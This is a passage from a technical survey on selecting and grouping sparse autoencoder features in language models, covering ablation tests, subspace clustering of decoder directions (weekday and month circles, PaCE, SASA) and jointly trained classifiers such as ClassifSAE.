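|---|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | 183 | 44 | 93% |
| Content words | 202 | 91 | 48% |
| Function words | 85 | 21 | 29% |
| All, including one number token | 474 | 157 | 62% |

These percentages measure how similarly the matched features behave, not how often both dictionaries select the same features. The table excludes tokens that have a feature in only one dictionary, so the overlap between two selections could well be lower. Many pairs also involve the same token at different layers, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of pairs.

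The differences can be large. Ablating the feature for "al" in layer 22 lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. (Cho and colleagues count "al" as a function word, although both features seem to respond to it in "et al.") By contrast, the features for "operatorname", a math typesetting command, had the same layer counts in all 13 layers where both dictionaries had such a feature. The team suggests that code and mathematics tokens have a narrow, well-defined use, while several features can jointly represent a common function word.

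The activation function doesn't fully explain the differences. For the same tokens, BatchTopK features generally disturbed later layers more than Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features did. But when the team compared TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of the same width on one layer, ablating the JumpReLU features did more damage. Sparsity also mattered. In TopK dictionaries, the average drop in a token's logit was 0.152 with 25 active features per token and 0.036 with 100. A token's output-based score can therefore depend heavily on a setting that the user of a public dictionary didn't choose.

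The paper's abstract also contrasts these dictionaries with Llama Scope "on the same base model", but the Llama Scope experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model built on it, not Gemma. In those experiments, the token returned to near its original rank after 96–98% of ablations, which suggests that other features could compensate. The difference could come from the language model rather than the dictionary, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere. Its advice to repeat ablations after switching dictionaries is based on the firmer Gemma results.

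### A checklist

This order puts the cheap tests first, so that the expensive ones only have to cover the features that are left.

1. Before ranking anything, set aside half of the labelled texts. Keep only the features that still predict the label on that half.
2. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole selection several times. If it keeps about as many features as it did with the real labels, the ranking has found nothing.
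3. Read the tokens on which each remaining feature is most active. Insert them into texts without the property, and paraphrase texts with the property to avoid them.
4. Repeat the ranking in a dictionary with another seed or from another SAE family. Compare both the selected features and their predictions.
5. If the features are meant to explain or change the model's output, ablate or steer them in the dictionary that will actually be used.

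## Grouping features with clustering methods from vision

When a dictionary has split a concept across several features, the user needs to select the whole group. For example, if each day of the week has its own feature and all days are equally common, a perfect "Monday" feature detects only a seventh of all mentions of days and has an F1 score of 0.25. The seven features together would detect every mention.

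The earlier rankings and tests need little change for this. If $G$ is a group of features, its contribution to the hidden state is

$$\mathbf{g} = \sum_{i \in G} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

The length of $\mathbf{g}$ can replace a single activation in a ranking, and subtracting $\mathbf{g}$ from the hidden state ablates the group. The direction of $\mathbf{g}$ may also show which day the text mentions. Finding the groups is harder. Many of the methods come from computer vision, where researchers had a similar problem with the hidden layers of image classifiers.

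### Three kinds of similarity

The result of any clustering depends on what it treats as similar. For SAE features there are three main options.

Comparing decoder directions by cosine similarity takes the least compute and requires no text. It groups features that add vectors with similar directions to the hidden state, so it should catch many concepts that are split across several features.

The second option is to group features by co-activation. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. It groups concepts that occur together, such as hospitals and surgery, but tends to miss split concepts, because a token that activates the "Monday" feature usually doesn't activate the "Tuesday" feature. Counting over whole documents instead of tokens would group the two, but would also add features for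 other calendar topics to the group.

The third option is to compare effects on the output. The user estimates how each feature changes many different outputs, for example with the gradient method, and clusters the resulting lists of effects. In the last layers, the logit lens gives a simple version. If the matrix $U$ turns the final hidden state into logits, feature $i$ changes the logits by roughly $f_i U\mathbf{d}_i$, so the dot product of two features' effects is proportional to

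$$\mathbf{d}_i^\top U^\top U\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

This amounts to comparing decoder directions while ignoring differences that don't affect the output. In earlier layers, the effects depend on the prompts and outputs the user picks, so the groups do too.

Feature absorption shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In the spelling experiments, the "short" and "starts with S" features don't co-activate on "short", and the direction of the "short" feature contains only a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Clustering by co-activation or direction would probably separate them. Clustering by output effects could group them, because they affect spelling similarly. This makes output effects attractive for selecting task features, but it is an inference from one case. The language-model experiments below all group directions.

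### Sparse subspace clustering

The best-known clustering method, k-means, groups points that are close to a common centre. This works poorly for a concept that spans several dimensions, because its parts can point in very different directions. Subspace clustering instead groups points that lie on the same line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin.

Sparse subspace clustering finds these spaces by writing every vector as a combination of a few of the others. For example, among the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −2), the third is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and the fifth is −2 times the fourth. The last two use none of the first three. Linking each vector to the ones it uses gives two separate groups, a plane and a line. The two vectors on the line point in opposite directions, so a method based on cosine similarity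 would put them as far apart as possible.

With real data the combinations are only approximate. A widely used version finds the coefficients $\mathbf{c}_j$ for vector $\mathbf{x}_j$ by minimising

$$\tau\|\mathbf{c}_j\|_1 + \frac{1-\tau}{2}\|\mathbf{c}_j\|_2^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\mathbf{x}_j - X\mathbf{c}_j\|_2^2, \qquad c_{jj} = 0,$$

where the columns of $X$ are all the vectors and the last condition stops a vector from using itself. This mix of an L1 and a squared penalty is called an elastic net. The L1 part keeps the links few, and the squared part spreads the weight over more vectors so that a group doesn't fall apart into fragments.

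The coefficients form a matrix $C$, and $|C| + |C^\top|$ gives the strength of the link between each pair of vectors. Spectral clustering cuts the resulting graph where the links are weakest. It computes the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian and runs k-means on them. The Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue for each disconnected piece of the graph, so if five eigenvalues are close to zero and the sixth is much larger, there are probably five groups.

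### Concepts as subspaces in image classifiers

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) applied this method to convolutional networks in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*. Each layer of these networks holds one vector for each location in the image. Earlier methods defined a concept as a single direction, but Vielhaben et al. argued that a concept such as "shirt" takes too many forms for one direction to capture, so they defined it as a subspace.

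They gathered vectors from many images, usually of one class, and clustered them with the elastic-net version. They removed outliers and repeated the first step on the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA) then gave each cluster a basis, with the number of dimensions estimated from the data. To see whether a new vector $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ expresses a concept, they measured the angle $\theta$ between the vector and the concept's subspace:

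$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|P\boldsymbol{\phi}\|}{\|\boldsymbol{\phi}\|},$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace. Computing the angle at every location gives a map of where the concept appears in the image.

For pictures of basketball, five clusters in the VGG16 network corresponded to shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor and walls of the gym. Five directions from ordinary PCA gave blurrier maps, and none picked out the ball. The comparison somewhat favours the clusters, since their five subspaces can have many more dimensions than five directions. It also relies on people judging the maps by eye.

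In a follow-up, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, connected the subspaces to the classifier's decision. They divide a hidden vector into one part $\boldsymbol{\phi}^l$ for each concept and a remainder perpendicular to all the concepts. In the last hidden layer, only averaging and a linear classifier with weights $\mathbf{w}$ come afterwards, so the parts' effects add up exactly:

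$$\boldsymbol{\phi}\cdot\mathbf{w} = \sum_l \boldsymbol{\phi}^l\cdot\mathbf{w}.$$

The left side is the class logit without its constant term. Each term on the right is one concept's contribution to the logit, so concepts can be ranked by their effect on the output without ablation. Vielhaben and colleagues report that reaching a given share of the prediction takes far fewer subspaces than directions. This is partly because each subspace can cover several directions.

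### Clustering concept vectors in Llama 2

In *PaCE*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied the elastic-net method to a language model. They first built a dictionary of directions with known meanings, rather than clustering hidden states directly. GPT-4 wrote about 30 short scenarios for each of 40,000 common words, and the team compared the hidden states for each word's scenarios with those for other words. They used the main direction of the differences as the word's concept vector.

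They clustered the vectors of the 10,000 most frequent words in Llama-2-13B-Chat. Joining the vectors from 19 layers gave 97,280 numbers per word, which they reduced to 1,712 while keeping 95% of the variance. They set the number of clusters to 200. They also set $\tau = 1$, so only the L1 part of the elastic net remained.

The listed clusters make sense, with separate ones for names, money, food and drink, and royalty. The link matrix also has dense blocks along its diagonal once its rows are sorted by cluster. These blocks are weak evidence, because the algorithm is designed to find clusters that produce them.

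A better test comes from their experiments on making Llama-2-7B-Chat safer. PaCE writes the hidden state as a sparse combination of concept vectors and subtracts the unwanted ones. The team tried several ways of choosing what to subtract:

| Concepts removed | Safety score |
|---|---|
| "Disgust", using a small dictionary of emotions | 50.2% |
| "Harmful", using the 10,000-word dictionary | 57.6% |
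| One cluster of 27 words, chosen by hand | 62.3% |
| The 10 words GPT-4 rated most undesirable | 65.1% |
| The 50 words GPT-4 rated most undesirable | 76.5% |

Removing the 27-word cluster worked better than removing one word, but removing ten words that GPT-4 chose for the task worked better still. The cluster contained "murder", "abuse" and "cruelty", but also "notorious", "armed" and "lure". Words with similar vectors aren't necessarily relevant to the same task, so a user who has found a cluster should still rank or prune its members.

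### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, clustered the decoder directions of actual SAEs to find concepts that need more than one dimension. They reasoned that an SAE would represent such a concept with many similar directions. Two directions are enough to reconstruct any point in a plane, but both must be active at once. The sparsity penalty favours many directions spread around the plane, with only one or two active at a time.

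If seven directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Directions on opposite sides have a similarity of about −0.90. A method that compared every member with the centre of its cluster would do badly here. A graph can still connect the whole circle by following links from neighbour to neighbour. (In practice the weekday features also share a common component, which brings all of them closer together.)

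For GPT-2 Small, the team used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 features into 1,000 clusters. A Mistral 7B dictionary with 65,536 features was too large for this. Its full similarity matrix would take about 17 gigabytes even with four bytes per entry. They used a simpler method:

1. Link every feature to the two features with the most similar decoder directions.
2. Delete links with a cosine similarity below 0.5.
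3. Treat each connected piece of the graph as a cluster.

This gave roughly 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 features. The number of links per feature hardly affected whether the weekday cluster appeared, but the threshold mattered. If it was too low, all the features merged into one cluster, and if it was too high, each feature ended up alone.

The researchers then ran text through the SAE, kept only one cluster's contribution, and plotted it. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months, with "winter" between December and January. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first measured how strongly the cluster was active.

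To find such structures without looking at every plot, Engels and colleagues defined a concept as truly multi-dimensional if it has two properties. It cannot be rotated into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, and it does not consist of alternatives that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. They measured the first property by the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations, and the second by the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band. On a combined score, the clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

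The team also tested whether Mistral 7B uses the weekday plane. They gave it questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, moved the hidden state for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the plane with an average. They then measured the old correct answer's logit minus the new one's, so a more negative number means a more effective intervention. In layer 8, where the SAE was trained, the difference was −2.01 with the plane from the cluster and −2.58 with a plane fitted to the hidden states using labels. In layer 6, the differences were −2.32 and 0.03. The cluster's plane, found without labels, was therefore nearly as effective in layer 8, where the comparison was fair to both planes, and much more effective in layer 6.

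This second test is necessary because clear geometry doesn't prove that a model can use a cluster for the task. GPT-2 also has clear circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing.

The team inspected around 2,000 of the Mistral clusters and saw no obvious multi-dimensional concepts besides days and months. They don't know whether such concepts are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering missed them. One improvement they suggest is to link features with either similar directions or similar activation patterns.

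### Looking for mixtures with k-subspace clustering

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for a different shape. If a model is unsure which of three situations it is in, it might represent its beliefs as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each situation. The point's weights on the corners, called barycentric coordinates, add up to 1.

Levinson grouped the 16,384 decoder directions of a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 9B with k-subspace clustering. This method works like k-means but replaces each centre with a subspace. It assigns every direction to the nearest subspace, refits the subspaces and repeats. The user has to choose the number of clusters, and Levinson tried 512 and 768. He then used a second network to search for corners in each cluster's contribution to the hidden state. Thirteen clusters of 4 to 26 features looked like a triangle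 or a tetrahedron, compared with three clusters from a random grouping.

Several features can also cover different parts of a triangle without the model using their mixture for anything. Levinson therefore checked whether the barycentric coordinates predict the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the cluster does. They did so for three clusters on texts near the corners and for four on texts in the interior, five clusters in total. None of the random clusters passed. (One caption in the paper counts a random cluster as passing the interior test, but the scores and the abstract contradict it.)

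This is less conclusive than it sounds. If five of the 16 clusters passed at random, all five would be among the 13 real ones 29% of the time. The test also compares two or more coordinates with a single feature. A regression on several features from the same cluster would be a fairer baseline, since it would show whether the triangle adds anything beyond more inputs.

In steering tests, a language model judged whether the text changed towards the intended corner. The eight clusters that qualified scored from 0.118 to 0.419, and the random clusters from 0.150 to 0.358. The highest score came from a cluster of six features that seems to track grammatical person, which had also passed the prediction test near the corners. Levinson treats the results as preliminary. They suggest that users can find candidate features by clustering, but that comparison with random groups of features is essential.

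### Building the groups into training

Clustering is meant to repair a dictionary whose features have already split. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) try to prevent the splitting by training an SAE whose basic unit is a group of features.

Their argument begins with a count. Suppose a concept forms a circle of radius 1 and only one feature may be active at a time. With ordinary non-negative activations, reconstructing every point to within 0.1 takes 32 directions, and to within 0.01 it takes 315. A group with two directions and signed activations can reconstruct the circle perfectly. In general, for a concept of dimension $d$ and length $t$, with at most $k < d$ features active for it, the number of directions $N$ needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ satisfies

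$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$.

Many SAEs could use two active features to represent a circle, so this bound doesn't always force a split. But an L1 penalty still encourages splitting, because an extra direction pointing straight at a state incurs a smaller penalty than two directions that add up to it. L1 encourages feature absorption for the same reason. The paper proves that, in an idealised case with a suitable penalty, adding such a direction always lowers the loss, even though the original directions already span the concept. The proof doesn't cover TopK.

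Subspace-aware SAEs (SASA) divide the code into groups of $r$ numbers. The encoder computes $\mathbf{p}_k = E_k\mathbf{x}$ for each group $k$ and keeps the $s$ groups with the largest $\|\mathbf{p}_k\|$. SASA applies no sparsity penalty inside a group, so splitting a concept up brings no sparsity benefit. A penalty on the singular values of $D_kE_k$ discourages groups from using unnecessary dimensions.

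On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 groups of six and kept 20 groups per token. This gives 120 active numbers, the same as in the TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs they used for comparison. (Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size.)

| Measure | Best of the three ordinary SAEs | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
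| Mean absorption, ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Interpretability score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The concept families include weekdays, countries and colours. A linear classifier identified the member of a family, such as the particular weekday, from either one group of six features or up to six ordinary features. The team chose these by how well they detect the whole family. This rule disadvantages a dictionary that splits a family into separate features, because it leaves out the features for individual days, which would be most useful for telling the days apart. So the test shows that the right information is easier to select in SASA, but it doesn't show that the ordinary SAEs lack it. The absorption test on families also compares a whole group with single features.

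Reducing each group from six numbers to two raised family absorption to 43.4%, nearly as high as in the best ordinary SAE. First-letter absorption, averaged with partial cases included, rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. The benefit for families therefore seems to depend on wide groups, while something else probably explains most of the improvement on first letters.

The result most relevant to feature selection comes from Mistral 7B, where the team ranked groups by how well the length of $\mathbf{p}_k$ separates month names from other tokens and took the best one. Removing that group's subspace from the hidden state cut the probability that the model would name a month from 86.1% to 40.9%. Adding a vector from the subspace to the hidden state on other prompts raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, compared with 5.9% for a random vector of the same length. Weekdays gave similar results. Changing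 the subspace of a group chosen by labels therefore also changed the model's output, although the test counted any month and not a specific one.

The drawbacks are lower reconstruction quality and groups that are harder to describe. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group's six dimensions. Someone who needs only months would have to find the region for months as well as the group.

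### Learning the clusters and the representation together

The methods so far cluster vectors that stay fixed. Deep Embedded Clustering, which Xie, Girshick and Farhadi proposed in 2016, changes the vectors during clustering. It first trains an autoencoder and runs k-means on its codes $\mathbf{z}_i$ to get initial centres $\boldsymbol{\mu}_j$. Each input then has a soft assignment to every cluster:

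$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|\mathbf{z}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{j'} (1 + \|\mathbf{z}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{j'}\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

From these the method computes a sharper target,

$$p_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij}^2 / n_j}{\sum_{j'} q_{ij'}^2 / n_{j'}}, \qquad n_j = \sum_i q_{ij},$$

and trains the encoder and the centres to bring $q$ closer to $p$. Squaring makes confident assignments more confident. If an input is assigned 0.6 to one cluster and 0.4 to another of equal size, its target is 0.69 and 0.31. Repeating this pulls the clusters apart, and no labels are needed. The weakness is that the method learns from its own guesses, so it can also reinforce a bad start.

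Vector quantisation uses hard assignment. It learns a codebook of vectors $\mathbf{e}_1, \dots, \mathbf{e}_K$ and replaces each encoder output $\mathbf{z}$ with the nearest one before the decoder rebuilds the input. Training reduces the reconstruction error and pulls $\mathbf{z}$ and its codebook entry towards each other. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so the method passes the decoder's gradient to the encoder as if the replacement had not happened. Vector-quantised latent concepts apply this to the token vectors of language models, with each codebook entry as a candidate concept.

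A codebook scales better than hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups and starts from the distances between all pairs. For a million tokens, that is about 500 billion distances. A codebook can learn from small batches and compares each token only with its $K$ entries. K-means can also work in batches, so any advantage over k-means has to come from the learned encoder. A smaller reconstruction error alone wouldn't show that the codebook's concepts are easier to understand or more relevant to the model's output.

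A codebook is also much more restrictive than an SAE. It is like a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ whose active feature always has the same strength. It can assign "May" to a cluster for months, but it can't also represent that the word is in a legal text and at the start of a question unless it has an entry for that exact combination.

### What changes between images and text

The weekday experiments show that clustering works on directions from language models, but not whether the vision methods would work on raw hidden states. Four properties of text make raw hidden states harder to cluster with these methods. Most of the failures described here follow from the formulas and have not yet been tested.

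An image patch showing a ball tends to look like a ball in any picture, but a token's hidden state also reflects the text before it. Methods that cluster by distance, such as k-means, Deep Embedded Clustering and codebooks, may therefore group tokens by sentence or topic instead of by the intended concept. To deal with this in their plots of Mistral's hidden states, Dalili and Mahdavi subtracted the average of each carrier sentence before looking for the circles of days and months. Luo and colleagues combine about 30 scenarios into one vector per word, which reduces the effect of context but also merges the word's different senses. They argue that PaCE can still handle "killing time", because a sparse decomposition would pick "spend" and "time" over "kill", but they did not test this.

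A hidden state may be the sum of 50 or more active features. If each feature comes from a different subspace, the sum usually lies in none of them, which breaks sparse subspace clustering's assumption that each point lies in one of the subspaces. Methods that assign each token to one cluster have the same problem, and soft assignments don't solve it. Assigning a token 0.5 to each of two clusters means that it might belong to either, but often both concepts are present at full strength.

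Experiments on Mistral provide evidence of this interference. When the model computes the answer to a weekday question, the main principal components of its hidden state show no circle for the answer. Engels and colleagues found one only after subtracting the parts of the hidden state that the starting day and the number of days could explain.

MCD's exact division of the logit fails for the same reason. It requires that a vector can be divided among the concepts in only one way. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two concept subspaces overlap, but this doesn't guarantee a unique division. Three different lines in a plane don't overlap, yet a point in the plane can be written as a sum of points on them in infinitely many ways. For the division to be unique, the concepts' dimensions must add up to no more than the size of the layer. Five concepts for basketball can easily meet this condition,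 but tens of thousands of concepts can't in a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

*Rare concepts.* A few concepts occur constantly in text, and a great many hardly ever occur. Deep Embedded Clustering handles this badly because its target divides by cluster size. If the first cluster is nine times as large as the second, the target for the earlier input with assignments of 0.6 and 0.4 becomes 0.2 and 0.8, and training pushes the input into the smaller cluster. This keeps one cluster from absorbing all the inputs when the true groups are similar in size, but it could split a concept that is common. Sparse subspace clustering has trouble with rare concepts instead, because it needs several examples of a concept to link together. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear only about ten times in a sample of a million, and the link matrix for that sample could have up to a trillion entries.

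*Dominant dimensions.* Hidden states in language models often have a few coordinates with very large values on almost every token. Suppose two states share one coordinate of 64 and are otherwise unrelated, with 4,095 random values of magnitude about 0.5. Their cosine similarity is 0.80, so any method based on distances or cosines would treat them as close even though the shared coordinate is uninformative. In PCA, a large coordinate that varies can dominate the first components. Subtracting the average state and rescaling the coordinates should help, but rescaling also amplifies noise in the small ones.

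Clustering an SAE's decoder directions avoids much of this. The SAE has already separated the concepts that occur together, and each feature counts once, however often it is active. The decoder's bias can absorb large constant coordinates. But the clustering can't recover a concept that the SAE never learned, and its groups may change with the SAE's random seed. The clustering also uses no information about the task, so the user still has to rank the groups by labels or by their effect on the output.

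## Training a classifier and the autoencoder together

Ranking and clustering both start from a trained dictionary and leave its features unchanged. The alternative is to add the task to the training loss, so that one optimisation learns the features and determines which serve the task. Researchers developed this approach on images well before anyone trained SAEs on language models.

### Dictionaries tuned by a classifier's loss

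Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010), in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, compared two ways to classify images with a dictionary. The usual way was to train the dictionary $D$ for reconstruction, freeze it, and fit a classifier to the codes. Their method trains the dictionary and the classifier's weights $W$ together:

$$\min_{D,\,W}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_s(y, W, \boldsymbol{\alpha}^\star(\mathbf{x}, D))\big] + \frac{\nu}{2}\|W\|^2,$$

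where $\ell_s$ is the classifier's loss on the label $y$ and the last term keeps the weights small. There is no encoder. The code of an image is the solution of an elastic-net problem:

$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}^\star(\mathbf{x}, D) = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}} \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{x} - D\boldsymbol{\alpha}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|\boldsymbol{\alpha}\|_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\|\boldsymbol{\alpha}\|_2^2.$$

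Reconstruction still defines the code, but the outer objective doesn't measure how well the code reconstructs the input. Under that objective, a dictionary is good if its codes make the labels easy to predict.

The difficulty is that the code's slope jumps wherever a direction switches on or off. Mairal and colleagues proved that the average loss has a gradient anyway, because such points make up a negligible share of the data. If $\Lambda$ is the set of active directions, the method computes

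$$\boldsymbol{\beta}_\Lambda = (D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda + \lambda_2 I)^{-1}\,\nabla_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}_\Lambda}\ell_s,$$

sets the rest of $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ to zero, and uses $-D\boldsymbol{\beta}\boldsymbol{\alpha}^{\star\top} + (\mathbf{x} - D\boldsymbol{\alpha}^\star)\boldsymbol{\beta}^\top$ as the gradient for the dictionary. With one active direction of unit length, this has a simple meaning. If a higher activation would lower the classifier's loss, the step turns the direction towards the image, and otherwise it turns the direction away.

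Inactive directions don't change. The same is true in a TopK SAE, where a classifier's gradient reaches only the features that are already active on an input. Joint training therefore depends on a reasonable starting dictionary and classifier. Mairal and colleagues first train the dictionary for reconstruction, then fit the classifier, and then train both together.

On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with a 300-direction dictionary for each digit, joint training cut the test error from 2.36% to 0.54%. With 50 directions per digit, the error was 0.96%, less than half that of the larger unsupervised dictionaries. A classification dictionary can apparently be small if it is trained jointly with the classifier. The gain was much smaller on a harder task, telling patches of paintings by Pieter Bruegel the Elder from patches of imitations. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 54.0%, each plus or minus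 about two points.

They also tried a mixed loss, which weights reconstruction by $\mu$ and classification by $1-\mu$, so that unlabelled images can contribute. Lowering $\mu$ step by step from 1 to 0 gave competitive results with as few as 300 labelled digits. But the classifier still takes the whole code as input, so training adapts the dictionary to the task without identifying which directions matter for it.

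### Reserving part of the code for a label

One way to get a known location is to split the code in advance. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Variational Autoencoder for Disentanglement Learning*, did this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder returns a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. For each labelled attribute $t$, such as smiling, they reserve one variable $z_t$ and call the rest of the code $\mathbf{z}_t^{\text{rst}}$. Training maximises

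$$\text{ELBO} + \sum_t \big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{excitation}}(t) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{inhibition}}(t)\big],$$

where the ELBO is the usual objective of a VAE. The excitation term measures how well the best classifier can predict the attribute from $z_t$ alone, and the inhibition term measures how well the best classifier can predict it from everything else. Training raises the first and lowers the second, so it moves information about smiling into one variable and also removes it from the others.

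In a model of celebrity portraits with one variable for gender and one for smiling, changing the gender variable also changed the smile and the sunglasses in the generated faces. The inhibition term reduced this problem. The evidence consists of example pictures, but the mechanism makes sense because the gender variable belongs to "the rest" when the attribute is smiling.

The same paper shows that information can leak out of the part of the code reserved for it. An unsupervised version, which has no inhibition term, reserves half the code for a digit's geometric properties, such as its rotation, and leaves the other half for its content. With eight variables in each half, a linear classifier still identified the digit from the geometric half with an error of 27%, compared with about 90% for guessing.

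### Learning a mask over fixed inputs

"Learned selection" can also mean learning only which of a fixed set of inputs to keep. In *Quick and Robust Feature Selection*, Atashgahi, Sokar and colleagues (2020) distinguish this from feature extraction, which creates new features. They sort selection methods into three families, each with a counterpart among the SAE methods. Filter methods score each feature and keep the highest-scoring ones, as the difference of means does. Wrapper methods test subsets of features with a predictive model, as CorrSteer's validation step does in a limited way. Embedded methods select features while fitting the model, like L1-penalised regression.

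Donà and Gallinari (2021), in *Differentiable Feature Selection, a Reparameterization Approach*, built an embedded method for choosing a few pixels from which a network can reconstruct the whole image. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so they learn a distribution over soft masks:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \mathbf{z} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

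The random vector $\mathbf{z}$ varies the mask during training. It has far fewer entries than the image has pixels, so the matrix $W$ makes the pixel choices depend on one another. This lets the method avoid picking neighbours that carry the same information. To get exact zeros, Donà and Gallinari stretch the values slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then clip them back to that range. If the stretched range runs from −0.1 to 1.1, a value of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0. The sparsity penalty is the expected number of pixels that stay above zero, which, unlike the actual number, changes smoothly with $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$.

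One could apply the same kind of mask to a finished SAE dictionary and replace the reconstruction network with a classifier. The mask would select features jointly but could not change them. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" are separate features, the mask can only keep both or drop one. FsNet, which Atashgahi and colleagues describe, resembles joint training because it combines reconstruction and classification in one loss, but its selector, like the mask, picks from the original inputs.

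In joint training, the user fixes in advance which positions in the SAE's code count as task features, and training changes what those positions contain.

### How ClassifSAE works

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) introduced ClassifSAE, which applies this to language models that already classify text. The method is meant to explain the labels a model gives, and it has five steps.

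1. *Record one hidden state per text.* For a model like GPT-J, the prompt contains the text and a numbered list of labels, and the hidden state comes from the last token before the answer. For a model like BERT, it comes from a special token that collects information about the whole text.
2. *Encode it with a TopK SAE.* Ten features are active per text, and the dictionary has twice as many features as the hidden state has numbers.
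3. *Attach a classifier to a reserved part of the code.* A single linear layer $g_\theta$ receives only the reserved features $\mathbf{z}_{\text{class}}$. It learns to predict $\hat y$, the label that the language model itself chose, whether or not that label was correct: $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = \mathrm{CE}(g_\theta(\mathbf{z}_{\text{class}}), \hat y)$, where CE is the cross-entropy loss.
4. *Penalise features that are active on too many texts.*
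5. *Train the SAE and the classifier on the weighted sum of the three losses*, then keep the reserved features and drop any that are almost never active.

The other features have no label to predict and only help with reconstruction. A reserved feature has no meaning assigned in advance, unlike a concept slot, which training ties to one named concept. Someone still has to read the texts that activate a reserved feature to work out what it means.

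The penalty in the fourth step works on batches of $B = 500$ texts with a target rate of $\gamma = 0.1$. For each feature $j$, let $\mathcal{I}_j$ be the 50 texts on which it is most active. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_j \sum_{i \notin \mathcal{I}_j} |z_i^j|.$$

A feature active on 40 texts incurs no penalty, and one active on 200 incurs a penalty on its 150 weakest activations. TopK would let a feature be active on every text, and L1 penalises even the strongest activations.

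The rate also determines how finely the method divides a class. Half the film reviews in the IMDB dataset are positive, so covering them without a penalty takes at least five features. Each of the four topics in AG News, a collection of news articles, takes at least three. The penalty therefore encourages feature splitting by design. In GPT-J, ClassifSAE found separate features for technology companies and for cybersecurity and spam, which are useful subtopics for a reader. But a different $\gamma$ would probably have produced a different number of them, so the count is weak evidence of how GPT-J itself divides the topic.

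The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + 1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

Le Bail and colleagues scale the reconstruction loss so that always returning the batch average gives a loss of 1. This loss has a weight of 0.01, so improving from the batch average to a perfect reconstruction lowers the total by only 0.01. A four-label classifier that starts by guessing has a loss of about 1.39, so the classifier's loss dominates at first. It probably falls quickly, because the model's answer is easy to read from a layer so close to the output, and the other two terms then have more influence.

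Training uses 10 million hidden states, so it repeats each of the 120,000 AG News training texts about 83 times and each of 12,000 tweets in another dataset about 830 times. Le Bail and colleagues say this repetition makes some features in a plain SAE active on a large share of the texts, which is one reason for the penalty.

### Results on seven language models

Le Bail and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: AG News, IMDB, and two collections of tweets from the TweetEval benchmark, one labelled for offensive language and one for sentiment. They fine-tuned BERT, DeBERTa-v3, two Pythia models and GPT-J on each dataset. For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the weights fixed and learned a short prompt vector instead.

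Every method had to find 20 concepts. Independent component analysis (ICA) separates the hidden states into statistically independent components. ConceptSHAP learns directions from which a small network can recover the model's decisions. HI-Concept adds a loss that rewards concepts whose removal changes the prediction. The fourth baseline is a TopK SAE trained on the same texts without the two extra terms, and a logistic regression selects its features after training. This comparison most directly tests whether learning the selection during training helps.

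The results for GPT-J, averaged over the four datasets, were:

| Method | Labels recovered | Label flips | Concept similarity | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 3.1% | 0.01 | 100% |
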